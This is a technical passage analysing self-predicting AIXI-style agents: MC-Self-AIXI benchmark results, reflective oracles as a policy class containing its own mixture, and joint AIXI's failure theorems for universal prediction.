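MC-AIXI chooses its rollout actions at random. MC-Self-AIXI instead chooses them with a second context-tree predictor, which learns from the agent's own actions and so serves as an approximate mixture policy. The rest of the search is the same. Veness and colleagues had tried a similar change in a preliminary test in 2010. A learned rollout policy improved results in a maze, and they saw similar behaviour in other tasks.

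Catt and colleagues don't specify whether the self-model updates its counts on the simulated moves within a rollout. The corrected action value and equation 3 differ on this point. Veness and colleagues update their environment model during a simulation and restore it afterwards.

The five tasks come from the 2010 paper, and in each the agent has only partial information:

- **Kuhn poker:** a betting game with three cards. The agent acts second against an opponent that plays an equilibrium strategy.
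- **Biased rock-paper-scissors:** the opponent plays at random, except that it repeats rock after winning with rock. The agent receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
- **Cheese maze:** a mouse sees only which neighbouring cells are walls, so several places look the same. Finding the cheese gives 10, entering a free cell costs 1 and hitting a wall costs 10.
- **Tiger:** gold lies behind one of two doors and a tiger behind the other. Listening costs 1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door gives 10 for the gold or −100 for the tiger.
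- **4×4 grid:** the agent receives 1 when it reaches one corner and then starts again from a random cell. Its observations never show where it is.

Each agent played each task once, for 10,000 steps, with 500 simulations per move. At step $t$ it made a random move with probability $0.2\times0.999^t$, or about 200 random moves per run. Catt and colleagues kept the runs shorter than those in 2010 to compare how quickly the agents improved.

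The same number of simulations can take different amounts of computing time, because MC-Self-AIXI must also predict every action in its rollouts. In the grid, an action and a percept take two bits each, so this doubles the number of bits to predict in each rollout step. In the cheese maze and Tiger, the action adds two bits to the percept's nine.

### Results

The table gives the average reward per step over the last 2,000 steps. The final column contains the near-optimal averages that Veness and colleagues obtained with random rollouts, often using more experience or more simulations.

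| Task | Moves searched ahead | MC-AIXI | MC-Self-AIXI | Near-optimal MC-AIXI (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 2 | 1.98 | 1.93 | 0.06 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 4 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Tiger | 5 | −0.29 | 0.5 | 1.12 |
| Cheese maze | 8 | −1.0 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| 4×4 grid | 12 | 0.0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The poker figures can't be ordinary winnings, because the best possible average against this opponent is 1/18, or about 0.06 per round. Veness and colleagues added a constant to all rewards to avoid negative numbers, and subtracted it before reporting results. The largest loss in a round is two chips, so the 2023 figures probably still include an offset of 2. If so, both agents lost slightly, averaging −0.02 and −0.07 per round.

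Catt and colleagues found no significant difference in poker or rock-paper-scissors. They give no error bars, but a rough estimate for rock-paper-scissors agrees with them. If the rounds were independent, each average would have a standard error of about 0.02, and the difference of 0.05 would be just under twice its own standard error.

The paper describes MC-Self-AIXI as approaching optimal performance in the other three tasks. The agent matches the 2010 result in the grid and comes fairly close in the cheese maze, but it earns less than half as much reward in Tiger.

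The baseline seems to have found almost no reward in two of these tasks, which partly explains the large differences in the table. Its average of −1.0 in the cheese maze is what a mouse would get by walking through free cells and never finding the cheese. In the grid, an agent that moved at random would reach the corner about once every 49 steps and earn about 0.02 per step, so the baseline's average of 0.0 was no better than chance.

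### Did the self-model cause the improvement?

The pattern across tasks suggests that the self-model contributed, since it helped in the three tasks with the longest look-ahead. In poker the search looks only two moves ahead, so 500 simulations cover nearly every possible future and rollouts hardly affect the choice. In the grid it looks twelve moves ahead. There are 1,024 possible sequences for the first five moves alone, too many for the search to try them all, so rollouts usually supply most of the twelve moves.

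In Tiger, random rollouts can hide the better action. A random move loses about 30 points on average, and the total over four random moves has a standard deviation of about 99. If the agent has listened once and divides its 500 simulations equally among the three actions, this noise gives each action's estimated value a standard error of about 8. The true difference between listening again and opening the more promising door is only 5.5 points, so the agent would often choose wrongly. If the rollouts followed good play, the standard error would fall to about 1.6. This calculation ignores the tree, which replaces some of the random moves with better ones. Veness and colleagues needed 25,000 simulations per move to play Tiger well with random rollouts.

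Too little exploration may also explain part of the baseline's failure. Catt and colleagues note that the original agent can reach optimal performance with more computation and data. But in the cheese maze, Veness and colleagues needed only 2,500 steps, a quarter of the 2023 baseline's experience, and the same 500 simulations per move. Their agent made about 2,200 of its moves at random while it learned, whereas the 2023 baseline made only about 200 random moves in 10,000 steps. The baseline may therefore have learned too little about the maze for any planner to succeed.

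MC-Self-AIXI found the cheese with the same small amount of exploration, so exploration doesn't explain the whole difference. But each agent was run only once, so chance could explain much of it. An agent that happens to find the cheese early can learn how to return to it, while an unlucky one may settle into a routine that avoids both walls and cheese. Averaging over 2,000 steps of the same run doesn't reduce the effect of this luck. Several runs from different random seeds would show how often each agent gets stuck.

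### The one-step choice remains untested

Catt and colleagues say their results match the theory, which predicts that both agents will eventually perform optimally. But for these two programs, the prediction doesn't depend on Self-AIXI's convergence theorem. Veness and colleagues explain that with enough simulations, the tree covers every future up to the search limit and rollouts no longer affect the estimates. Both agents would then make the same choices if they had the same environment model, even if the self-model were useless.

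A closer test would remove the tree and estimate the value of each possible first action only from simulations with the self-model. Veness and colleagues tested a similar planner without a tree, but its later moves were random. With the same experience and number of simulations as their tree search, it did almost as well in four of the five tasks above and somewhat worse in rock-paper-scissors, where it earned 0.20 and the tree search earned 0.25. Even random later moves are often good enough in these tasks, so results on them are weak evidence about whether a self-model can replace a search.

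An extended version of Tiger, which Catt and colleagues didn't include, is harder. The agent starts in a chair, can hear the tiger only while seated, and must stand before it can open a door. Tree search earned 3.97 per step, while the planner without a tree earned −0.97, close to what it would get by listening forever. Standing up helps only if the agent then opens the right door, but a random later move is just as likely to open the wrong one. In plain Tiger, the agent can open a door with its current move, so predicting its later choices matters less.

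A good self-model could solve this problem by predicting that the agent will choose the right door once it stands. But an agent that rarely stands has few chances to learn this about itself, and the sensible off-policy condition assumes that this difficulty doesn't arise. Neither paper reports a planner that uses a learned self-model without a tree, in this task or any other.

Catt and colleagues leave a fuller demonstration to future work and suggest using large sequence models for both predictors. A search of the preprint server arXiv found no replication or larger test of Self-AIXI from 2024 to 2026. The most similar later experiment is Kim and Lee's comparison of AIQI with MC-AIXI, which used three of the same tasks. Their agents began with at least 99% random moves instead of 20%.

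AIQI doesn't search, so its success in those tests is better evidence that a one-step choice works than the 2023 results are. But unlike Self-AIXI, AIQI doesn't have to simulate its own behaviour. Small errors in Self-AIXI's two models can build up over a long simulation, and Kim and Lee didn't test an agent that has this problem and no search tree.

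## Reflective oracles: a policy class that contains the agent's own policy

The proofs that Self-AIXI approaches optimal behaviour, with or without random exploration, assume that its policy class contains the policy it follows. A designer can add a deterministic agent's own policy to an existing class, but the enlarged class suits only that agent. A general theory needs a class that can be defined without reference to any particular agent. The class should include every computable policy and the policy that an agent arrives at by using the class. Researchers used reflective oracles to find the first broad class of this kind in 2015 and 2016.

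### Why an agent's policy tends to fall outside its class

A mixture can be added to its own class without changing, but Self-AIXI's policy $\pi_S$ isn't an average of the class's members, so adding it changes the mixture policy $\zeta$. That may in turn change $\pi_S$, as it does for the exploring agent that starts from the erring policy.

Large classes also raise a problem of computability, because no computable mixture can dominate all computable policies. An agent that relies on a dominant mixture over these policies therefore cannot be run on a computer alone. Suppose that some program computes a mixture over all computable policies. Another program could run it at every step and take whichever of two actions the mixture gives less probability. This contrarian policy is computable, so it belongs to the class. But the mixture gives each of its actions a probability of at most 1/2, so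 it gives the first 20 together a probability of less than one in a million. This probability shrinks toward zero as the policy takes more actions, whereas dominance would require it to stay above a fixed positive number.

Extra computing power only moves the obstacle to a larger class of programs, as Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*. Programs that can consult a halting oracle, a device that reveals whether any ordinary program will ever stop, can compute a mixture that dominates the original class. But these programs form a larger class, which contains a contrarian for every mixture they can compute. With a stronger oracle, programs can compute a mixture that dominates this larger class, but they then form a still larger one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) presents reflective oracles as an alternative to this endless hierarchy, since a single oracle answers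 questions about the machines that use it.

### The grain-of-truth problem

Game theorists encountered the problem first, because players who try to predict one another are in the same position as an agent that predicts itself. In 1993 Kalai and Lehrer studied players in an infinitely repeated game who respond optimally to their beliefs about each other. They proved that the players end up close to a Nash equilibrium if those beliefs contain a grain of truth. They could give only a small example of a class that satisfies this condition.

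Their example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each policy in the class cooperates until a set time, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The class also includes a policy that never defects first. A player who expects an opponent from this class should cooperate until the opponent is likely to defect soon, and then defect. Once anyone has defected, the opponent will never cooperate again, so the player should keep defecting. The best response is therefore also in the class.

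This example works only if other simple policies are left out. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that it fails once tit-for-tat is added. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. If the opponent may be playing tit-for-tat, an agent can do better by cooperating right after the opponent defects, to find out whether cooperation will resume. No policy in the enlarged class does this, so the best response may lie outside it. John Nachbar in 1997, and Dean Foster and Peyton Young in 2001, published results that seemed to rule out any rich class with a grain of truth.

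### What a reflective oracle answers

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) begins with matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are programs that predict each other by simulation, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever finishes. The paper's oracle avoids this loop because it answers without running anything.

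A query to the oracle consists of a program $T$, an input $x$ such as a history, and a fraction $p$ between 0 and 1. The program may toss coins and may itself consult the oracle. Roughly, the query asks whether $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ with probability greater than $p$. Write $\lambda_T^O(1 \mid x)$ for that probability when $T$ uses the oracle $O$. The oracle is reflective if for every $T$ and $x$ there is a number $q$ with

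$$\lambda_T^O(1 \mid x) \;\leq\; q \;\leq\; 1-\lambda_T^O(0 \mid x),$$

such that the oracle always answers yes when $p < q$ and always answers no when $p > q$. When $p = q$ exactly, it may answer at random, with any probability of yes.

If $T$ always halts with output 0 or 1, the two ends of the inequality are equal, and $q$ is the true probability. A program can then approximate $q$ by binary search. Ten queries locate it to within 1/1,024, but no number of queries can show that it is exactly, say, 1/2.

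If $T$ sometimes runs forever, $q$ is not fully determined. Suppose $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise never stops. Then $q$ can be anything from 0.5 to 0.8, and the oracle in effect divides the missing 0.3 between the two outputs. This is called completing the program, and it turns every program into a proper probability distribution.

### The program that does the opposite

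Self-reference usually makes such a device impossible. A program can contain its own source code, so it can query the device about its own output and then do the opposite. For example, let $T$ be a program that queries the device on whether $T$ outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

Let $r$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes. Then $T$ outputs 1 with probability $1-r$, and there are three cases:

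- If $1-r > 1/2$, the oracle must always answer yes, so $r = 1$ and $T$ never outputs 1, which is a contradiction.
- If $1-r < 1/2$, the oracle must always answer no, so $r = 0$ and $T$ always outputs 1, which is also a contradiction.
- If $1-r = 1/2$, the oracle may answer at random, and $r = 1/2$ is consistent.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with a fair coin toss. The same reasoning works for other thresholds. With a threshold of 1/3, the oracle answers yes with probability 2/3, and $T$ outputs 1 with probability 1/3.

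Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one oracle can satisfy all such requirements at once. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, extends the proof to programs with more than two outputs. The oracle's answers determine how often each program produces each output, and these frequencies determine which answers are correct. A reflective oracle is a fixed point, meaning that its answers remain correct when the programs use them. The proof relies on a fixed-point theorem, which requires every random mixture of yes and no to be acceptable whenever both answers are. Deterministic oracles don't meet this requirement, and the program above shows that no deterministic oracle can be reflective.

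### A class that contains its own mixture

For a fixed reflective oracle $O$, the policy class $\mathcal{P}^O_{\text{refl}}$ consists of every policy that a program can compute with access to $O$, including all ordinary computable policies. Leike and colleagues built the corresponding class of environments in 2016. They proved that it contains its own mixture environment, and that an oracle program can compute a policy that is optimal in that mixture. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives the same result for every prior that a program can approximate from below. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor say that the 2016 paper, which two of them worked on, did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They define the policy class explicitly and supply the missing proof.

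Completion solves a practical difficulty in defining a mixture over this class. No ordinary program can list exactly the programs that always halt, so a designer can't go through the computable policies one by one. After completion, every program gives a proper policy, so listing all programs lists the whole class.

The next difficulty is that the usual simplicity weights add up to less than 1. Dividing by their sum would correct this, but a program can only approximate the sum from below and never knows how much is still missing. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor avoid the division by writing a program $Q$ that consults the oracle about its own completed version, $\zeta$. It produces the next action with probability

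$$\lambda_Q^O(a_t \mid h_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi)\,\frac{\pi(a_{<t}\,\|\,e_{<t})}{\zeta(a_{<t}\,\|\,e_{<t})}\,\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t}),$$

where $\pi(a_{<t}\,\|\,e_{<t})$ is the probability that $\pi$ gives to the agent's past actions when it receives the past percepts. This is the ordinary Bayesian average, with each policy's weight updated on the actions so far. The definition isn't circular, because the denominator concerns only actions before step $t$, and $Q$ obtains it from the oracle without running itself.

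If the weights add up to 0.8, $Q$ fails to produce a first action 20% of the time, and the oracle decides how to distribute that probability. Completion can only raise the probability of an action, so multiplying the formula by the denominator gives

$$\zeta(a_{1:t}\,\|\,e_{1:t}) \;\geq\; \sum_\pi \omega(\pi)\,\pi(a_{1:t}\,\|\,e_{1:t}).$$

The completed policy $\zeta$ therefore dominates every policy in the class. It also belongs to the class, because a program with the oracle computes it. No mixture over the ordinary computable policies can both dominate all of them and be one of them.

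The contrarian policy still exists, but it no longer causes a contradiction. It queries the oracle on whether $\zeta$ gives action $a$ a probability above 1/2, then takes the other action if the answer is yes and $a$ if it is no. Whenever $\zeta$ favours one action, even slightly, the contrarian policy is therefore certain to take the other. Dominance limits how often this can happen. If the policy's weight is 1/1,024, the expected number of such steps is below ten, however long the interaction lasts. At all other steps, $\zeta$ must give both actions a probability of exactly 1/2. The oracle can produce these exact ties because its completions affect the value of $\zeta$.

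Kusum proves a more general closure property for predictors of binary sequences: any hypothesis that a program can compute from the forecasts of a predictor in the class also belongs to the class. This property helps a predictor learn rules that cover only part of the data. Suppose that every even bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable pattern. Kusum cites an earlier result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that standard Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this rule. The dominant predictor in the reflective class learns it. By closure, the class contains a hypothesis that applies the rule to the even bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts for the odd ones. The two can differ only on even bits, and dominance limits their total difference, in bits, to the length of the rule plus a constant. The predictor can therefore give the repeated bit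 a probability of 1/2 or less only a limited number of times. By the same reasoning, a reflective self-model would learn an agent's regular habit even if the agent's policy as a whole lay outside the class.

### Self-AIXI inside the class

Two theorems by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor apply this class to Self-AIXI. Theorem 30 covers an agent that predicts its actions with a dominant mixture policy $\zeta$ from $\mathcal{P}^O_{\text{refl}}$. If an ordinary program can calculate the probabilities of the agent's mixture environment $\xi$ to any chosen accuracy, then some Self-AIXI policy $\pi_S$ for $\zeta$ and $\xi$ also belongs to $\mathcal{P}^O_{\text{refl}}$.

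The proof shows how an oracle program would carry out Self-AIXI's choice. The program can calculate the probabilities of percepts and actions to any required accuracy, so it can estimate each action's value by averaging over all futures up to a distant horizon. With $\gamma = 0.9$, ignoring everything beyond 44 steps changes a value by less than 0.01. The program then uses the oracle to pick the action with the highest value.

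Theorem 30 limits the choice of environments because no program can list all the environments whose probabilities are computable, so the mixture can't cover them all. Theorem 31 removes this restriction by letting the programs that define environments use the same oracle as the policies. The mixtures over policies and environments then each cover every program in their class. The oracle must distinguish two types of output so that it completes a defective policy with actions and a defective environment with percepts. Meulemans and colleagues also use reflective oracles, along with a related construction called the reflective universal inductor, for agents with joint beliefs about themselves and the world.

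These theorems establish the first assumption in the proof by Catt and colleagues, that the policy class contains the agent's own policy. Since $\zeta$ dominates $\pi_S$, the agent's forecasts of its own behaviour merge with its actual behaviour. But the theorems don't show that the agent behaves well, and the sensible off-policy condition remains unproved for these classes.

Agents whose priors contain a grain of truth can still play poorly. Leike and colleagues show this with two Bayesian agents that play matching pennies without knowing the game. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always chooses heads. Either could win every round by changing its routine. But each starts with a prior under which any departure from its routine would very probably end all future reward, so neither changes.

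Beliefs about oneself can have the same effect, even in the reflective class. The following construction is an illustration, not a published result. The agent knows the rules of the two-move game in which playing $a$ twice earns 0.6 and playing $b$ twice earns 1. Any dominant mixture policy has a pessimistic version that makes the same forecasts until the first $b$ and predicts $a$ at every later step. The agent's self-model gives nearly all its weight to the pessimistic version and a tiny weight to the original. That tiny weight is enough for the combination to dominate the whole class.

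As long as the agent plays only $a$, the two versions make identical forecasts, so its experience never shifts weight between them. It always expects to follow $b$ with $a$ and earn nothing, so it never plays $b$. Theorem 30 applies and the agent's policy belongs to the class, but the agent earns 0.6 per episode forever, whereas AIXI would earn 1. The off-policy condition therefore can't hold for every dominant self-model in the class.

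Random exploration would eventually expose the error. An oracle program can easily add random actions to Self-AIXI's choice, so the exploring agent's policy should also belong to $\mathcal{P}^O_{\text{refl}}$. Kim and Lee's proof for exploring Self-AIXI assumes that the policy class contains the agent's own policy, but does not establish it. Combining the two results would give a near-optimal self-predicting agent without the off-policy condition, although neither paper does this.

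### Why the policy may have to be random

Theorems 30 and 31 provide a stochastic policy because actions can tie. A program that estimates two values with increasing accuracy will eventually distinguish 0.6 from 0.5, but it can never confirm that two values are exactly equal. If it waits to choose an action until one value is clearly higher, it will never choose when they are tied.

Fallenstein and colleagues solve this with a single oracle call. They construct a program that outputs 1 with probability

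$$\tfrac12\big(1 + Q(a) - Q(b)\big)$$

and ask the oracle whether this is greater than 1/2. If $Q(a) = 0.6$ and $Q(b) = 0.5$, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes $a$. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because both actions are equally good. With more than two actions, the agent compares each new action with the best one so far.

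A deterministic optimal policy always exists, such as one that breaks ties in alphabetical order. But Leike and colleagues note that an oracle program typically cannot compute such a policy, because the alphabetical rule requires recognising ties. A Self-AIXI that breaks ties by a fixed rule may therefore fall outside the policy class, even though by its own estimate it gets as much reward as one that breaks ties at random.

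### How the class escapes Nachbar's impossibility result

Nachbar's result concerns infinitely repeated games such as matching pennies, in which no single action is always at least as good as the others and a player suffers if the opponent can foresee its move. As Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor present it, no policy class for such a game can have all four of these properties:

- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other's actions.
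- **Caution and symmetry:** the class remains the same under simple changes to its policies, such as swapping the names of two actions.
- **Purity:** for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, every random policy in the class has a deterministic counterpart in the class that takes only actions to which the random policy gives a probability above $\varepsilon$.
- **Consistency:** each player always has a nearly optimal response in the class.

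The reflective class has the first, second and fourth properties but lacks purity. To show this, Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor list all oracle programs as $T_1, T_2, \ldots$ and define a policy that at step $t$ queries the oracle for the action $T_t$ would take, then takes the other one. Suppose $T_7$ computed a deterministic counterpart of this policy. At step 7, $T_7$ would take some action with certainty, the oracle would report it correctly, and the policy would take the other action with certainty. $T_7$ would then have taken an action to which the policy gives probability zero, so it is not a counterpart after all. The same argument rules out every program on the list, so the policy has no deterministic counterpart in the class.

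Whether a policy is deterministic matters because in matching pennies a deterministic player loses every round once the opponent has learned to predict it. Players who predict each other correctly in this game can both respond optimally only if they randomise. Players in the reflective class can randomise, and Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor prove that Bayesian players who know the repeated game and use $\zeta$ to predict each other eventually play almost as they would in a near-equilibrium.

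Foster and Young object that this randomising requires exact ties. If a small random number is added to each player's payoffs, one action is almost certainly slightly better than the other. Rational players then stop randomising and become exploitable if their opponents learn to predict them. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor reply that the reflective class is countable, so it can't cover payoffs shifted by arbitrary real numbers. For the games it does cover, the oracle's completions can adjust the players' beliefs until the two actions are exactly equal in value. The reply is mathematically sound, but the equilibrium still depends on the oracle keeping the two actions exactly equal, and a player with slightly inaccurate beliefs would strictly prefer one of them.

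### Approximating the oracle

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to each of the oracle's answer probabilities, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is. Leike and colleagues proved in 2016 that limit-computable reflective oracles exist for programs with two outputs, and the 2025 paper extends the result to any finite number of outputs.

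The proof uses a search that, at stage $k$, assigns provisional answers to the first $k$ queries on a list, each a probability that is a multiple of $2^{-k}$. The search runs the programs in those queries for $k$ steps and checks that the answers agree with the programs' outputs so far. If they agree, it refines the answers at stage $k+1$. If no refinement works, it returns to stage $k$ and tries other answers. Each stage has finitely many options, so the search can return to it only finitely often, and the answers converge to those of a reflective oracle. Stage 10 already has about $10^{30}$ possible sets of answers, so the result is only of theoretical interest.

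If the designer chooses an oracle of this kind, every policy in $\mathcal{P}^O_{\text{refl}}$ is limit-computable, including Self-AIXI's. Leike and colleagues contrast this with environment classes like AIXI's, for which optimal policies aren't limit-computable. The reflective version of the ideal agent is thus closer to computable than the original, even though its class contains agents as powerful as itself.

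Limit-computability also shows that a reflective oracle is weaker than a halting oracle. Suppose that every reflective oracle revealed which programs halt. A program could then use this to calculate how a limit-computable reflective oracle would answer a question about the program itself. Because it would calculate the answer instead of asking, it could do the opposite with certainty, and no answer would be consistent. Reflective oracles avoid this contradiction because they can answer arbitrarily about programs that never halt.

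### One oracle among many

Many reflective oracles satisfy the definition, and the choice among them can affect behaviour. Suppose two players each receive 1 if they choose the same side of a coin and 0 otherwise. If the other player chooses heads with probability $s$, the expected payoff is $s$ for heads and $1-s$ for tails. The program that compares these payoffs outputs 1 with probability $\tfrac12(1 + s - (1-s)) = s$. A reflective oracle can make both players choose heads, both choose tails, or both toss a fair coin. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in any game with rational payoffs, each Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle in this way.

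The multi-agent results require all agents to share one oracle. In the coin game, a player whose oracle favours heads and a player whose oracle favours tails would each expect to match the other, and both would receive nothing. They might learn from their mistakes in repeated play, but the guarantee would no longer apply, because a policy computed with one oracle need not belong to the class defined by another. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify. They suggest, more speculatively, that the assumption might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

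The assumption is easier to accept for a single self-predicting agent, because the same agent holds the beliefs about itself and about its environment. The real environment doesn't have to consult an oracle, as long as it belongs to the class. But the choice of oracle still affects what the agent can believe about itself. Any policy, even one that no computer could approximate, belongs to the class under some reflective oracle, because an oracle may assign any completion to a program that never halts. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor show that every computable policy belongs to the class whichever oracle the designer chooses, and they leave open whether this is true of any other policy.

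## Joint AIXI: one distribution over actions and percepts

Self-AIXI has separate beliefs about the world and about itself, even when a reflective oracle supplies both. A more direct way to make an agent predict its own actions is to treat the alternating record of actions and percepts as one sequence and apply Solomonoff induction to it. Wyeth and Hutter call the agent that plans with this predictor joint AIXI. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that such an agent would fail. Wyeth and Hutter tried to prove this and found both negative and positive results. They showed that the agent's predictions can go wrong for some sequences of actions, but nobody knows whether the agent ever produces such a sequence.

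### One set of weights

Joint AIXI considers every distribution $\nu_1, \nu_2, \ldots$ over whole histories that a program can approximate from below. Their weighted average is the universal distribution:

$$\xi_U(h) = \sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(h)$$

Each $\nu_i$ is a universe. The class includes semimeasures, whose probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. The shortfall is the probability that the history ends there, for instance because the program generating it has halted or entered an endless loop.

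To predict the next percept, the agent conditions on the history and on the action it is considering:

$$\xi_U(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \sum_i w_i(h_{<t}a_t)\,\nu_i(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t), \qquad w_i(h_{<t}a_t) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi_U(h_{<t}a_t)}$$

(Wyeth and Hutter's formula for the updated weight omits the prior weight $w_i$, evidently by mistake, since the calculation that leads to it includes the factor.) A universe that gave the action a high probability gains weight, and its predictions about the next percept then count for more. Multiplying the percept predictions together gives an environment:

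$$\xi_J(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\xi_U(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)$$

Joint AIXI plans optimally in $\xi_J$, alternating maxima and sums as AIXI does. It assigns probabilities to its own actions but uses them only to update the weights. It still assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step.

Suppose the agent can either take a reward of 0.5 and stop, or start a project with another machine of the same design. If it starts, it then either finishes its own part or quits, and the project gives a reward of 1 only if both machines finish. The other machine doesn't react to anything the agent does. The agent considers two universes equally likely. In the diligent universe, it starts with probability 0.8, and each machine finishes with probability 0.9. In the lax universe, all three probabilities are 0.2.

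AIXI, with one environment for each universe, expects the other machine to finish with probability 0.55, so it gives starting a value of 0.55. For joint AIXI, starting raises the weight of the diligent universe from 0.5 to 0.8, and finishing raises it to about 0.95. If the other machine's result arrives only at the end, joint AIXI gives starting a value of about 0.86.

Wyeth and Hutter call this rule somewhat short-sighted because the agent doesn't count the actions it intends to take later as evidence about earlier percepts. If the other machine's result arrived before the agent had to finish its own part, joint AIXI would value starting at 0.76. The other machine would be the same, but the agent would have only one action as evidence when it predicted the result.

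### Why two separate mixtures cannot express the link

Self-AIXI's beliefs also imply a distribution over whole histories, $\xi^\zeta$, which averages over all pairs of environment $\nu$ and policy $\pi$ with weights $w(\nu)\,\omega(\pi)$. Because each weight is a product, learning which policy is correct gives no information about the environment. Conditioning $\xi^\zeta$ on an action therefore gives the mixture environment $\xi$, and an agent that planned optimally with $\xi^\zeta$ would be AIXI.

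The universal distribution $\xi_U$ is more general than $\xi^\zeta$. If a program can approximate an environment and a policy from below, it can also approximate the universe that they form together. That universe is on joint AIXI's list, so $\xi_U$ dominates $\xi^\zeta$. The list also contains universes in which a single short program generates both the actions and the percepts, such as one that runs the same code in two machines.

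Wyeth and Hutter mention a third mixture between these two. It is built by keeping only each universe's percept predictions, which turns the universe into an environment, and then averaging the environments with weights updated only on percepts. With the two universes of the project example, this gives 0.55, as AIXI does. Over the full class, the third mixture dominates both $\xi$ and $\xi_J$. Actions count as evidence under some of its hypotheses and not under others, so experience could favour either kind. Wyeth and Hutter don't analyse an agent that uses this mixture.

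### Learning a rule that covers only some of the symbols

The theorems about joint AIXI follow from an older result about prediction. Solomonoff induction learns to predict any sequence that comes from a computable distribution. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) studies sequences in which a computable rule governs only some of the bits. The motivation was classification. For example, a program that learns to read handwriting sees an image, then its label, then another image. The label may follow from the image by a simple rule even if no computable distribution describes which images arrive.

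Their test case is the rule that Kusum later used, that every even bit repeats the bit before it. They proved that for some choice of odd bits, the universal distribution $M$ never becomes certain of the even ones:

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty} M(\omega_{2n} \mid \omega_{<2n}) < 1$$

The proof builds a sequence that $M$ repeatedly predicts will end. For a fixed number $n$, a program starts with an empty string $z$ and approximates $M$ from below. Whenever the approximation assigns probability greater than $2^{-n}$ to $z$ followed by one bit, the program appends the other bit to $z$. The rejected strings each have probability greater than $2^{-n}$, and their probabilities sum to at most 1, so the program extends $z$ fewer than $2^n$ times. After the last extension, it runs forever without adding another bit.

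At that point $M$ assigns the two one-bit extensions of $z$ a total probability of at most $2\times2^{-n}$. But $z$ is fairly probable, because a short program containing $n$ can run the same process, print $z$ and then output nothing more. Describing $n$ takes at most about $2\log_2 n$ bits, so $M(z)$ is at least roughly $1/n^2$. For $n = 20$, ignoring constant factors, the chance that another bit follows $z$ is less than one in a thousand. Joining such strings for larger and larger $n$ gives an infinite sequence in which this happens again and again.

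Writing every bit of this sequence twice makes it obey the rule. After the first copy of a bit, the second should be certain, but infinitely often $M$ still gives at least a fixed share of its probability to the sequence ending. This failure is mild because, as Lattimore and colleagues point out, the probability of the correct bit never falls below some positive constant, and a predictor that only compares the probabilities of 0 and 1 eventually guesses correctly every time.

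Solomonoff's own remedy is to divide out the missing probability:

$$M_{\text{norm}}(b \mid x) = \frac{M(xb)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}$$

With this change, the predictor learns the rule, whatever the odd bits are. More generally, let $f$ be a computable function that halts on every finite string and either predicts the next bit or abstains. If $f$ makes infinitely many predictions along a sequence and all of them are correct, the probability that $M_{\text{norm}}$ assigns to the predicted bits tends to 1.

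The proof compares the two possible next bits at a position where $f$ makes a prediction. If a program prints the history and then the wrong bit, running $f$ alongside it shows where the mistake occurs, so one can cut off the output there. The wrong continuation therefore has no more weight, up to a constant factor, than the programs that print exactly that string and stop. The correct continuation also receives weight from programs that print it and continue. An unpublished theorem by Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky implies that along any infinite sequence, the weight of programs that stop becomes negligible compared with the weight of those that continue. The wrong bit's share of the weight therefore tends to zero.

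Lattimore and colleagues give no rate for this convergence. They also leave open whether the result holds for rules that involve chance, such as one where each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it 90% of the time.

### The failure theorems and the positive result

Wyeth and Hutter apply these results by putting actions in the odd positions and percepts in the even ones. Their test environment, $\mu_{\text{id}}$, has two actions, 0 and 1, and no observations. The reward always equals the action, so the best policy is to play 1 forever.

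Their Theorem 6 restates the negative result for $\xi_U$. Theorem 7 follows from it: there is an infinite sequence of actions $a$ for which

$$\xi_J(a_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) \to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

The left side is the probability that every reward so far equals the action, as it does in this environment. It tends to zero because infinitely many factors in the product are below some fixed number less than 1. If that number is 0.9, a hundred such factors reduce the probability to less than 0.00003.

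By Theorem 8, $\xi_J$ does not dominate AIXI's mixture environment $\xi$. Since $\xi$ contains $\mu_{\text{id}}$ with some positive weight, it gives these rewards at least that much probability, while $\xi_J$ gives them less and less probability. Joint AIXI therefore lacks the grain of truth about environments that AIXI has by construction, even though Joint AIXI's hypothesis class is more general. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that $\xi$ doesn't dominate $\xi_J$ either, because treating actions as evidence should sometimes improve predictions.

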